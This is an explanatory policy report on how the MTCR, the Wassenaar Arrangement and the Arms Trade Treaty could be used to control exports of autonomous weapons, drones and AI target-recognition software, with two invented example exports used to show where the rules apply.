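# Using existing export control regimes to limit the spread of autonomous weapons

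## How export controls work and why they are proposed for autonomous weapons

Export controls are national rules that require a government licence to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Western governments have coordinated these rules since 1949 so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply go to another. Several proposals would apply these controls to autonomous weapons without waiting for a new treaty, most often through three instruments. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a voluntary arrangement, created in 1987, on exports of missiles, drones and their technology. The Wassenaar Arrangement, also voluntary, has 42 member states, which agree on control lists for conventional arms and for dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses). The Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) is a binding treaty on transfers of conventional arms, in force since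 2014.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) uses nearly the same words, but reports that states remain divided over the definition after more than ten years of discussion.

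The definition depends on who or what chooses the target, not on how the machine flies. A drone (an aircraft without a crew on board) may fly itself from takeoff to landing while a person watching the video decides whether to fire. Many civilian camera drones can also fly themselves. Targeting is autonomous when software compares sensor data with a description of a target and attacks on a match, without a person approving that particular strike. A loitering munition, a drone that circles an area until a target appears and then destroys itself striking it, may or may not be autonomous in this sense. If an operator picks a truck on a screen and the munition only follows it, a human has selected the target.

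Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed drones able to strike independently have already been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Outsiders have trouble checking such claims. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) points out that a "smart" missile may look the same as a "dumb" one of the same type, because an observer can see the sensors but not the algorithm. Export rules have the same problem. Their entries for drones mostly describe range, endurance and payload, so two airframes with identical figures meet those entries equally, whatever software picks the target.

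### From control list to enforcement

A control list uses technical parameters to define the items that nobody may export without a licence. Each state writes the list into its own law, usually following one that a group of states has agreed. Exporters compare their products with the entries, a step called classification. If a product meets the parameters, the exporter applies to the national licensing office for a licence. The application describes the item, names the buyer and the final user, and normally includes a signed statement of what the item is for.

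Officials then assess the risk by looking at the likely use, the buyer's record and the chance that the goods will end up with somebody else. Their discretion depends on the instrument. The MTCR prescribes a strong presumption of denial for its most sensitive items, meaning that governments refuse except in rare cases. The ATT obliges its parties to weigh, among other things, whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of the laws of war. A licence may carry end-use conditions, such as a ban on resale without consent or a right to inspect the goods after delivery. Customs officers, auditors and prosecutors enforce the controls. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* lists the obstacles they face: covert procurement networks, front companies, false end-user certificates, and third countries that pass controlled goods on.

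National governments make the licensing decisions. Neither the MTCR nor the Wassenaar Arrangement issues licences or inspects anyone. Their members share guidelines and control lists, exchange information and make every collective decision by consensus. Because each member licenses its own exports, two members may apply the same list entry and still decide differently about the same buyer.

Export control lists cover software and technology as well as hardware. Kolja Brockmann, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), explains that dual-use entries have subcategories for both, and that the Wassenaar list of military items gives each its own heading. Two tests link these controls to the hardware.

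Software is controlled if it has been specially designed or modified for the development, production or use of a listed item, or if a control list names it outright. Autopilot code written for a listed drone would meet the first condition, but the general operating system it runs on would not. As Brockmann notes, states differ in how strictly they interpret "specially designed or modified", so exporters in different countries may get different answers about similar programs.

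In export controls, "technology" means specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. It can be blueprints, formulae, models or manuals, or technical help from one engineer to another. Controls apply only to "required" technology, meaning information needed to reach or exceed the controlled performance of a listed item. For example, if a list covers drones above a certain endurance, a power-system design that enables a drone to exceed that limit is required technology, but instructions for painting the drone are not.

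Both kinds of control generally exempt software sold openly to the public, published information and basic scientific research, even if they could be useful to an arms maker. These exemptions protect ordinary science and commerce, but they also cover a good deal of AI, since developers share many algorithms and models openly.

Catch-all controls require a licence for an unlisted item because of its end use or end user. According to SIPRI, the usual grounds are use in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their delivery systems, or military use in a destination under a United Nations arms embargo. These controls therefore do not cover an unlisted component for a conventional weapon in a country under no embargo, unless the exporting state has adopted wider rules.

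Software and technology can also cross borders without a physical shipment. Officials call it an intangible transfer when someone emails or downloads a file across a border, or when an expert passes on know-how in person. Customs officers have no physical goods to inspect, so enforcement depends on the exporter's own compliance system and on specialised audits with digital forensics. Some companies and researchers do not realise that they are exporters. MTCR members listed the "serious risks and challenges" of these transfers among their concerns in the statement marking the regime's 35th anniversary.

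### The three instruments and their members

The instruments differ in purpose and legal force, and only the ATT legally binds its members. The descriptions below of the two voluntary arrangements follow the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems*. The number of treaty parties comes from Solmirano's *Status of Participation* (2026), which also counts 25 states that had signed without joining and 52 that had done neither as of 26 August 2026.

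| Instrument | Legal force | Members | Purpose | What triggers control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTCR | Voluntary political understanding | 35 states | Limit the spread of missiles and drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction | An item on the common list, where range and payload decide how strict the rules are |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Voluntary arrangement | 42 states | Transparency and responsibility in transfers, to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms | An item that meets the parameters of the munitions list or the dual-use list |
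| ATT | Binding treaty | 118 states | Common standards for the arms trade; an end to illicit trade and diversion | A transfer of conventional arms in one of eight categories, or of related ammunition or parts |

Membership matters most where the drones come from. Six large suppliers stand as follows.

| Supplier | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Member | Member | Signed, no longer intends to join |
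| China | Outside | Outside | Party |
| Türkiye | Member | Member | Signed only |
| Israel | Outside, follows the guidelines | Outside | Signed only |
| Iran | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| Russia | Member | Member | Outside |

The treaty column follows the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status*. None of the six belongs to all three instruments. Of the six, only China is party to the binding treaty. It has joined neither voluntary arrangement, although according to the Elcano Royal Institute it has tried to join the regimes it does not belong to. Israel is not a member of the MTCR. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) describes it as adhering to the guidelines, but the MTCR's official list of adherents contains only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. Israel's restraint is therefore its own policy, which it can change alone. Iran has no commitment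 under any of the three instruments.

### Why use regimes that already exist

The practical argument for using export controls is that they already operate. Licensing offices have control lists and staff who understand them, and the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia and most of the European Union already take part in both voluntary arrangements. A new instrument would have to build much of this from nothing. Its prospects are also poor, since the UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with two more years of discussion planned and no commitment to binding rules.

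The history of arms control gives the argument some support. In a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Scharre and Lamberth compare attempts at arms control since antiquity and find that success tends to build on earlier success. For example, the 1997 ban on landmines probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier. They also find that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether states comply with it. Their example of an informal arrangement that works is the Australia Group, an export control regime for materials used in chemical and biological weapons. This suggests that being voluntary weakens the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement less than one might expect.

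Export controls also require less of governments than a ban does. States hesitate to give up weapons they value, and Scharre and Lamberth rank military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control. A licensing rule lets a state keep the weapon and decide who else gets it. States outside the regimes resent them for the same reason. The Elcano Royal Institute quotes critics who say the regimes work like a cartel, though it considers the charge unfair. In 2022 China introduced a UN General Assembly resolution that called instead for universal and non-discriminatory agreements on proliferation. The 88 states that voted for it included Russia and South Africa, which both belong to the MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement.

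### Doubts about controlling a general-purpose technology

Scharre and Lamberth set out the main doubt about controlling AI in a CNAS study of October 2022. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine. Because civilian firms develop it and it is widely available, a regime that tried to "bottle up" AI would need a great many actors to comply and would probably fail. States would also struggle to agree on what to prohibit. Soldiers could understand a rule of "no gas", but "no AI" would resemble a pledge in the 1890s to fight without industry. Compliance is also hard to check, since a state can change what a weapon does with a software update after an inspection.

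Scharre and Lamberth think control may still be possible, because states did regulate particular uses of industrial technology, such as exploding bullets and poison gas, and might do the same for particular military uses of AI. They suggest, among other options, restricting physical characteristics that outsiders can see and that are difficult to alter, namely size, weight, power, endurance and payload, instead of software. A government worried about swarms of small antipersonnel drones would then prohibit all armed small drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Control lists already use parameters of this kind, so export controls suit this approach better than the general pessimism about controlling AI would suggest. The drawback is that a rule about payload also restricts remotely flown drones.

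Later work considers particular files and shipments rather than AI in general. Brockmann accepts that controls cannot reach every widely applicable model "without causing serious disruption to AI development and commercial trade". But he notes that many arms producers collect and label their own training data or commission a proprietary set, which makes it easier to show that the resulting software was made for a weapon. Controls are therefore hardest to apply to off-the-shelf models, which a buyer can put to military use even if the developer did not intend it.

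Brockmann raises a further problem that better-drafted control lists would not solve. Treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons set out when a licensing officer should refuse an export, but states have not agreed which uses of military AI are dangerous enough to justify refusal. An officer who correctly identifies an autonomous weapon can therefore apply only the general criteria for conventional arms. To that extent, export controls depend on the stalled talks they are meant to bypass, unless governments set out their own positions first. Brockmann proposes that they do, and lists integration into fully autonomous weapon systems as a use that might deserve particularly strict control.

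Members also cannot easily change the Wassenaar lists, because the consensus rule allows any member to block updates. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five security agreements as models for AI governance, notes that Russia has been accused of doing so.

Refusing to export a weapon can also create new suppliers. Scharre and Lamberth warn that export controls may push a country to build what it cannot buy. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium, Türkiye started its military drone industry after failing to obtain American models, while China sold drones to customers whom MTCR rules kept the United States from supplying. The Consortium estimates that more than 100 countries have now developed or bought military drones, so controls on remotely flown aircraft come late. The case for controls is stronger where a component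 is still scarce, and it is uncertain how long good targeting software will remain scarce.

### Two invented exports

Two specific cases help show where a rule applies and where it does not, which is hard to see from general arguments about "AI" or "drones". Both cases are invented.

**Export A** is a complete loitering munition, shipped with its targeting software installed. It has a range of 40 km, an endurance of 45 minutes and a 3 kg warhead, and it selects its own targets. It is an autonomous weapon system under the definition above and is clearly a military product.

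**Export B** consists of an unarmed civilian quadcopter, a small drone with four rotors, which also flies for 45 minutes, and a trained target-recognition model, which the buyer downloads separately. The model is a file that lets a computer find chosen kinds of object in camera images. Neither part is a weapon on its own. After the export, the buyer would still have to load the model, fit an explosive and write the code that makes the drone attack the objects it recognises.

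## The Missile Technology Control Regime and large drones

The MTCR is the oldest of the three instruments and has the strictest rule, the strong presumption of denial. Its founders wrote that rule for missiles able to carry a nuclear weapon. The regime covers drones according to their payload and range, so it matters mainly for large ones. Since 2020, the United States has largely stopped applying the presumption to those large drones.

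### Category I and the origin of its thresholds

The regime consists of guidelines on how governments should decide on exports and a technical list, the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024). Category I of the annex covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg at least 300 km, along with their main subsystems and production facilities. The drone entry names cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones, so a large unarmed surveillance drone has the same status as a cruise missile.

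Both numbers go back to a US Defense Department working group that met in June 1983. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, Tom Karako's reform paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reproduces an account of the meeting. A staff member at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory estimated that the lightest nuclear payload a new nuclear state was likely to develop would weigh 450 to 1,000 kg, and the group settled on 500 kg. For the range, the group looked at Korea, the most compact region to which such missiles might spread. Planners there would want to keep launchers well behind the demilitarised zone and hit targets well beyond it, so the shortest useful range was about 300 km.

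The annex defines payload and range broadly. Payload is everything a drone carries that does not keep it in flight, including cameras and munitions. Range is the greatest one-way distance the drone can fly on full fuel at its most efficient speed, even if its radio link fails much sooner. Licensing officers must also consider whether the user could trade one for the other. For example, a drone sold as carrying 400 kg over 900 km might be able to carry 500 kg over 600 km, which would put it in Category I.

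Governments apply the presumption of denial whatever the buyer's purpose. The guidelines allow exceptions on "rare occasions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The buyer's government must then give a binding promise not to pass on the item or copies of it without consent, and the exporting government takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. The guidelines allow no exception for Category I production facilities, because a new factory creates a new supplier. Officers also weigh six factors, including the buyer's missile programme and the risk that terrorists obtain the item, but none of the six concerns how a weapon selects its targets.

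### Category II and the no-undercut rule

Category II covers drones that can fly 300 km with any smaller payload, as well as many engines, navigation systems and materials. Governments decide these exports case by case. This category includes some of the best-known armed drones. The Turkish Bayraktar TB2, for instance, carries about 150 kg, so Türkiye can export it without overcoming the presumption of denial.

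Because members review exports case by case, they could compete for sales by approving exports that others have refused. To prevent this, they follow a no-undercut rule, under which members agree to deny an export if another member has denied it. The rule does not bind suppliers outside the regime. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative's reference page *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* lists the country's membership application as still under review.

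### Where the annex mentions autonomy

The word "autonomous" appears once in the annex's 82 pages, in Category II entry 19.A.3. It covers drones that fall below the other thresholds but meet two conditions. The drone must be able either to control its own flight and navigation or to fly under human control beyond the operator's direct sight. It must also have an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres, or a design that allows for one.

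The regime controls spraying drones because they could disperse chemical or biological agents. The United States added a matching entry, 9A120, to its own control list in 2004 (Federal Register, 2004). The entry covers a farm drone with an autopilot and a 30-litre pesticide tank, but not a loitering munition that picks its own targets. "Autonomous" in this entry refers to flight, and remote control beyond the operator's sight also meets the requirement.

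Item 19 of the MTCR annex lists software that coordinates the subsystems of drones with a 300 km range, but has no such entry for spraying drones. An exporter could therefore need a licence for a spraying drone but not, under Item 19, for its flight software.

Other entries are more closely related to targeting but do not mention autonomy. Category I includes guidance sets, which measure a vehicle's position and velocity and send steering commands. Category II includes imaging sensors and scene-matching equipment designed or modified for Category I systems. Such equipment can steer a weapon to a known place, but recognising a truck or a person and deciding to attack is a different task. A recognition system might use a listed camera, but the annex has no entry for the decision to attack.

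Software written for a large drone could still qualify. Under the annex's definitions, "specially designed" software has no other use, while "modified" software has been intentionally changed to suit a particular purpose but may still have other uses. A company that adapts a general recognition model to link the sensors and flight controls of a drone with a 300 km range might therefore need a licence for the adapted version, though the original model would remain outside the annex.

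### Exports A and B against the thresholds

Neither invented export meets any of the annex's entries for complete drones or the software that coordinates them.

| Entry | Requirement | Export A (loitering munition) | Export B (quadcopter and model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category I drone | 500 kg payload and 300 km range | Not met: 3 kg warhead, 40 km | Not met: far too small |
| Category II drone | 300 km range, any payload | Not met | Not met |
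| Category II spraying drone | Autonomous flight, or remote flight beyond sight, and an aerosol dispenser over 20 litres | Not met: no dispenser | Not met: no dispenser |
| Coordination software | Designed or modified for a drone with a 300 km range | Not met | Not met |

Export A falls well below the regime's range and payload thresholds. Even if its stated range of 40 km reflected only the reach of its radio link, it would have to average 400 km/h to cover 300 km in its 45 minutes of flight. Its warhead weighs less than one per cent of the Category I payload.

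A component might still require a licence. The annex lists aircraft satellite navigation receivers with specially designed anti-jamming features, unless they are for civil or commercial services. If Export A used such a receiver, a company shipping the receiver separately would face Category II review. That review would cover the receiver's resistance to jamming but not the targeting software.

Export B is even further from the thresholds. The annex exempts software in the public domain, so it would not cover an openly published recognition model. It would not cover a proprietary model either, because the buyer wants the model for a quadcopter that the annex does not list.

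The regime's catch-all control could cover either export, but only if the authorities suspected a link to nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If a government learned that the buyer of Export B planned to release a nerve agent, it could require a licence and refuse it. It could not use the catch-all control to do this if the buyer planned only to attach an ordinary explosive.

### Proposals for other criteria

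Several proposals would judge drones by features other than payload and range. A working group convened by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, listed swarming, speed and stealth among the features that make a drone worrying.

Stealth, speed and swarming would not be equally easy to write into a control list. Stealth has a precedent, because the MTCR annex already lists stealth devices for the missiles and drones it covers. Engineers can measure speed. Swarming is harder because it depends largely on coordination software, which a supplier could add after delivery. Swarming is also an imperfect proxy for autonomous targeting, since a person might choose every target for a swarm and a drone operating alone might choose its own.

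According to NTI, an MTCR delegation discussed autonomous drones with Israeli officials and aerospace companies in July 2018. Adding an entry for autonomous targeting would still be a large step for a regime concerned with the delivery of weapons of mass destruction, and all 35 members, including Russia, would have to agree. They could not even agree on a US proposal to loosen the rules by introducing a speed limit.

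### How the United States changed its interpretation

The United States first raised the matter with the other members in 2017. In March 2018 it proposed moving drones below a certain maximum speed from Category I to Category II. According to the Congressional Research Service, the proposal included a definition of "cruise missile", a term the annex uses but does not define.

Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Eases Export Controls on Drones* reports that two years of talks produced no agreement, and on 24 July 2020 the Trump administration acted alone. It would treat selected Category I drones that could not exceed 800 km/h as Category II. The administration argued that the guidelines set a presumption, which a government may overcome at its own discretion. Allies had asked the United States not to do this. In Shephard Media's *Allies remonstrated with US on new UAV export policy*, Rachel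 Stohl of the Stimson Center described "great and widespread opposition" among the closest allies. The Biden administration kept the policy.

Biden made his own change on 3 January 2025, with a national security memorandum that loosened a 1993 policy. The Arms Control Association's *Biden Administration Loosens Missile-Related Export Policy* explains that under the old policy the United States had generally exported only to the strategic missile programmes of France and the United Kingdom. The new guidance allowed more flexible case-by-case review of Category I missiles, drones and space launchers for certain partners with strong export controls. It kept the presumption of denial but applied to more kinds of system than the 2020 rule. Later that year, CSIS considered it unclear whether officials had put the guidance into practice.

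On 15 September 2025 the State Department went further, announcing that it would review requests to export drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighter aircraft, case by case under the general US policy on conventional arms. Reuters' *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* reported that this opened the way for the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reapers, which are large armed drones, to Saudi Arabia.

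The Reaper has a propeller and flies well below 800 km/h, so the 2020 rule should have made it easier to sell. Karako says it didn't because the State Department's nonproliferation offices wrote the instructions for applying the rule, and the resulting process added delays and conditions. The formal change of category evidently mattered less than how officials used their discretion.

The 2025 policy may matter more for autonomous weapons than the 2020 rule did. Under the 2020 rule, jet-powered combat drones that met the Category I thresholds and flew faster than 800 km/h were still subject to the presumption of denial. They now receive the same kind of review as fighters. Karako noted in the CSIS discussion *MTCR Reform* (2025) that this review still covers human rights and the protection of technology. Cruise missiles remain subject to the presumption of denial. A large loitering munition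 flies like a drone but strikes its target like a missile, so officials will have to decide which review applies.

According to CSIS's *(Still) Awaiting Launch*, American policy has since also moved towards promoting exports of space launch technology. The regime has not changed its rules on drones. The last plenary that NTI records took place in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023, and the only change in the March 2024 annex concerns a type of steel. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) shows that the European Union still used that annex when it revised its dual-use list in November 2025. The 500 kg and 300 km thresholds therefore remain in force for all members, although the United States applies its own interpretation.

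### The dispute over restraint

Michael Horowitz and the Center for a New American Security argued in a 2017 report on drone proliferation that drones are not missiles, and that refusing to sell them had let China and others take the market. The first point has some support in RAND studies from 2014 and 2018, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that played down the risk of states turning drones into cruise missiles.

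Karako agrees about drones but thinks the regime's problem is more general. In his view, the regime succeeded because Western countries dominated the technology, a small group of suppliers could concentrate on particular buyers, and the missiles were directly linked to nuclear weapons. Armed drones today have many suppliers and mostly carry conventional weapons. He argues that refusing exports encouraged Türkiye, South Korea and Israel to develop their own industries and left buyers to China, which attaches fewer conditions.

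Defenders of the regime can cite its record on missiles. Even Karako credits the presumption of denial with helping to stem or reverse programmes from Iraq to South Africa and Brazil. Those buyers needed foreign parts and had few places to get them. Their cases are weaker evidence that the same rule can slow the spread of drones, which many more countries know how to build.

The defenders also argue from precedent. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that weaker rules for drones could justify weaker rules for conventionally armed ballistic and cruise missiles. Events have partly supported this. The January 2025 guidance covered missiles, and a bill in Congress would end the presumption of denial for exports to NATO members and other close allies. Karako wants a presumption of approval for close allies that covers missiles and help with building them.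 But the regime as a whole has made no such decision.

Dent and Rumley, writing for the Washington Institute, welcome the 2025 reinterpretation but want the administration to combine it with updated nonproliferation standards and strong safeguards.

### Who acquired armed drones, and from whom

The available figures show that the United States limited its exports of Category I drones. The Congressional Research Service lists only four countries that have received them from the United States, and all four (France, Italy, Germany and the United Kingdom) belong to the MTCR. Press and expert reports also name China and the United Arab Emirates as exporters of drones in this class, although an Emirati official denied in 2018 that the country produced or exported them.

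Other suppliers served the wider market. In the CSIS discussion, Kari Bingen named China, Türkiye and Iran as the leading exporters of armed drones. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium estimates that more than 100 countries have developed or bought military drones, which also suggests that American restraint did not prevent their general spread. But that estimate includes unarmed and small models, so it does not show how far the largest armed drones have spread.

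The best-known example only partly supports the critics' argument. Karako attributes Ukraine's use of Bayraktar TB2s instead of American drones in February 2022 to MTCR restrictions. But the TB2 is a Category II drone, and Türkiye is a member of the regime. An American company could have offered a drone of the same size without facing the presumption of denial, so the thresholds alone do not explain why Ukraine bought Turkish drones. The earlier history supports the critics better, since Türkiye began building military drones after it failed to obtain American models.

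These figures do not show how many countries would have large armed drones today if the United States had sold them freely. A proper test would compare similar buyers before and after a supplier changed its rules, and would separate Category I drones from smaller ones. The 2025 policy may make such a comparison possible. If Saudi Arabia and other new customers buy American drones instead of Chinese ones, the critics will have been right that American refusals mainly led buyers to other suppliers. The defenders' warning will look stronger if these customers buy both, or if other MTCR members relax their own rules in response.

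## The Wassenaar Arrangement, small drones and AI software

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers many of the small drones that the MTCR leaves out. Its members maintain a Munitions List, which covers drones designed or modified for military use, and a dual-use list, which covers civilian drones mainly based on how long they can fly. Neither list has an entry specifically for autonomous targeting.

### The two entries for drones

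Military drones come under entry ML10 of the Munitions List. North Macedonia's version, which the WTO publishes, lists both remotely piloted aircraft and "autonomous programmable vehicles". A military drone therefore needs an export licence whether a person or a program chooses its targets. Other entries cover bombs and missiles (ML4), military equipment for finding and recognising targets (ML5), and military software (ML21). The UK government's *The Export Control Amendment Regulations 2025* (2025) describes members' latest changes to ML10 and ML21 as revised definitions and editorial amendments.

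Officials can decide for themselves whether to license the export of a listed item, because the Arrangement has neither a presumption of denial nor an equivalent of the MTCR's no-undercut rule.

Civilian drones come under the dual-use entry, 9A012. The Federal Register printed the American version in January 2026. To be covered, a drone must be capable of controlled flight beyond the operator's "natural vision", meaning human sight without aids other than glasses or contact lenses. It must also meet one of two conditions:

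- it can fly for an hour or more; or
- it can fly for at least 30 minutes but less than an hour, and can take off and fly stably in gusts of 46.3 km/h (25 knots).

These conditions do not include cameras, payload or target recognition. A surveying drone that flies for 70 minutes is on the list, while a civilian drone that flies for 25 minutes is not, even if it carries excellent recognition software.

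### The 2018 proposal to list autonomous weapons

*Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) proposed adding lethal autonomous weapons and their critical components to the Wassenaar lists. Philip Chertoff, then a law student, wrote the paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The UN talks had concentrated on how states would use such weapons and paid little attention to terrorists and other armed groups. Chertoff thought these groups were the greater danger, because they care less than professional armies about whether a weapon is predictable and may even want indiscriminate violence. He chose the Wassenaar Arrangement to avoid long negotiations over a new regime.

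The paper tests the idea against the Arrangement's own criteria for dual-use items. Members should list an item only if they can describe it clearly and objectively, it is not widely available outside the membership, they can control its export effectively, and no other regime already covers it. Chertoff judged that military autonomous weapons met all four criteria, since few states were developing them and expertise was concentrated in a few institutions. An export control definition could also be broader than one for a ban and include weapons that are nearly autonomous.

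One objection to export controls is that an armed group can modify a commercial drone instead of buying a military one. Chertoff replied that blueprints and algorithms are not enough without tacit knowledge, the skill that comes from working with a technology. The known modifications were crude. In one case, a Mexican cartel's drone carried a bomb on a string.

Complete autonomous weapons already need a licence under the Munitions List, so the proposed new entry would make the most difference for components and software. The claim that these have limited availability is weaker than it was in 2018, because drones have spread widely and several large suppliers are outside the Arrangement. The argument that building such weapons requires tacit knowledge still has some force, since it takes practice to fit an explosive and make a drone attack reliably. But a group that can download a trained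 recognition model no longer has to develop its own.

### How the United States and China changed their drone rules in 2026

The Wassenaar members have not adopted Chertoff's proposal, and the United States has relaxed its controls on small civilian drones. From 20 January 2026, exporters could send listed drones with less than an hour's endurance to most Wassenaar members without a licence. Previously, they could send them without a licence only to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. The Commerce Department justified the change by saying that such drones were widely available abroad. It expected the change to reduce licence applications by only 30 a year.

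On 13 August, the department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), went further. It removed the wind tolerance criterion from 9A012 and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls from 30 minutes to three hours. Drones with an endurance below three hours are now subject only to anti-terrorism controls. According to the law firm WSGR, they can be exported without a licence to every country except Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Syria, as long as the buyer and the use are not prohibited. The sanctioned regions of Ukraine are also excluded.

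The August rule also tightened some controls. Many drones that used to fall outside 9A012 because they flew for less than 30 minutes or handled wind poorly are now on the list if they can fly beyond the operator's sight. They are therefore now subject to military end-use controls, which require exporters to check for military users and uses when a sale involves Burma, Cambodia, China, Iraq, Nicaragua or Venezuela.

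The Bureau also lifted national security controls on software and technology for drones that can fly for less than three hours, but kept the anti-terrorism and military end-use controls. Short-endurance drones that carry certain thermal cameras, lasers or navigation sensors are an exception and remain under national security controls. The law firm Steptoe explains that officials worried adversaries would buy cheap drones to remove these parts. The Bureau made no such exception for drones with advanced recognition software.

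A different part of the rule may matter more for autonomous weapons. If a maker adds even one feature for a military customer that a civilian version would lack, the Bureau wants the exporter to check whether the drone belongs under the stricter entry for military aircraft. Software that attacks targets without approval would probably be such a feature, but software that finds people in images might not be, because rescue services use it too.

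China announced its own changes on 19 October 2026, effective from 18 November. Chen's *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes them. China is not a member of the Arrangement, but it uses the wind test that the United States had just dropped. The table compares how the three sets of rules treat drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight. It leaves out special rules for range, sensors and spraying equipment.

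| Endurance | Wassenaar-based 9A012 | United States since August | China since November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | Not listed | Anti-terrorism and military end-use controls | Not listed |
| 30 to 60 minutes | Listed if stable in strong gusts | Same | Simplified procedure if stable in strong gusts |
| 1 to 3 hours | Listed | Same | Simplified procedure if stable in strong gusts |
| 3 hours or more | Listed | Licence for all but three countries | Licence |

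Under the simplified procedure, an exporter files information before each shipment and receives an export certificate. The procedure does not help American buyers because, according to Xinhua's *China strengthens export controls on drone-related dual-use items to U.S* (2026), China has reviewed listed drone exports to the United States strictly and case by case since 5 August.

Two of China's entries come closer to covering autonomy than anything in 9A012. One covers autopilots specially designed for drones. The other covers certain radio equipment for export-controlled drones, including equipment that lets one ground station control more than ten aircraft. The ten-aircraft threshold gives officials a measurable way to check for swarms, but neither entry covers target selection.

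### Algorithm, training data and trained model

These drone rules do not settle when a recognition model itself needs a licence. Brockmann's 2026 analysis for SIPRI addresses this by tracing an AI system through its development. Developers set a goal, prepare data, choose a learning method and train the model. The evidence of military purpose usually increases as development proceeds.

The algorithm is the procedure by which a machine learns patterns from data. Developers can use the same algorithm to train a model to recognise tanks or tumours. Brockmann concludes that a basic algorithm would usually not count as "required" technology, even if the finished model did.

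**Training data** can reveal more about a system's intended use. Raw images do not enable much by themselves, but developers select, label and augment them for a purpose. A large collection of street photographs could serve many products, whereas a set of thermal images that labels armoured vehicles by type and weak point suggests a weapon. Brockmann thinks such labelled data could count as controlled technical data.

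The **trained model** contains weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that hold what the system has learned. Officials may treat the model as software or as technology. Either way, they would look at how far it enables a particular function of a controlled item, and its training data can help show this.

The approach works best when one company completes every stage for a known customer, and less well when the stages take place in different countries. A buyer could import a general model and train it further domestically on its own pictures of military vehicles. The imported model would show no military purpose, and the finished model would not be exported.

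### Classifying exports A and B

Export A, the loitering munition, is a military item under ML10 or ML4, depending on how the national authority classifies it, and exporting it from any Wassenaar member requires a licence. The same would apply if a person chose the targets. If the maker later sent an update that let a remotely operated version choose its own targets, the update would also need a licence, as software modified for a listed weapon.

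The quadcopter in Export B can fly for 45 minutes. If it can fly beyond the operator's sight, its classification under the Wassenaar-based entry depends on whether it is stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h. An American exporter no longer has to consider wind and could send the drone to most countries without a licence. A Chinese exporter would use the simplified procedure if the drone were stable in those gusts.

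The model could fall into any of three positions.

| Version of the model | Likely classification | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose-built to find military targets for an armed drone | Military software (ML21) | Yes |
| General-purpose and sold commercially | Unlisted | Only under a catch-all control |
| Openly published | Generally exempt | Generally no |

ML21 can apply even though the quadcopter is a civilian product, because it also covers software specially designed or modified to let unlisted equipment perform the military functions of listed equipment. A model made to turn a quadcopter into a guided weapon would fit that description well, but the authorities would still need evidence of its purpose, such as the contract or the training data.

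A general-purpose model that recognises cars, people and buildings would not meet this test, and the usual catch-all controls would rarely cover it. If the seller adapted the model to help operate a listed quadcopter, the adapted version might come under the dual-use entry for drone software. In the United States, software under that entry would now usually face only anti-terrorism and military end-use controls.

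Exports of explosives for small drones might be easier to control than exports of the drones' AI recognition software. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022) names dozens of explosives, including RDX and HMX, and covers any other explosive with a detonation velocity above 8,700 metres per second, which a chemist can measure. Nobody has agreed on a comparable number that separates military from civilian recognition software.

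### Remedies and earlier attempts to list software

As remedies, Brockmann suggests that states could say which uses of AI should trigger controls, explain how they interpret "required" and "specially designed", add sensitive AI technologies to the control lists, and extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and buyers.

Guidance would be the easiest to issue, and it would help exporters in different countries reach the same answer about purpose-built models, but it would not bring general-purpose models under control. Wider end-use controls could, but only if the seller knows or suspects what the buyer intends, and the developer of an openly published model may not know who has downloaded it. Agreement on which uses are dangerous depends partly on diplomacy. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported in September that 128 states had agreed on a document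 that could lead to rules on autonomous weapons, but the document contains no instructions for licensing officers that states have adopted so far.

New list entries would give exporters the clearest obligation, and governments have tried this with software before. In 2013 the Wassenaar members added controls on "intrusion software", which can be used to break into computers and spy on their users. According to Chertoff, the drafters also included technology for developing such software, and the wording could be read to cover any code that exploited a vulnerability. Security researchers share such code to repair flaws, so the entry threatened their work. After they protested, the United States persuaded the other members to accept narrower wording and exemptions in December 2017. The entry stayed on the list, though some objections remained. Chertoff concluded that drafters need to define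 software more carefully, not that they should exclude it from controls.

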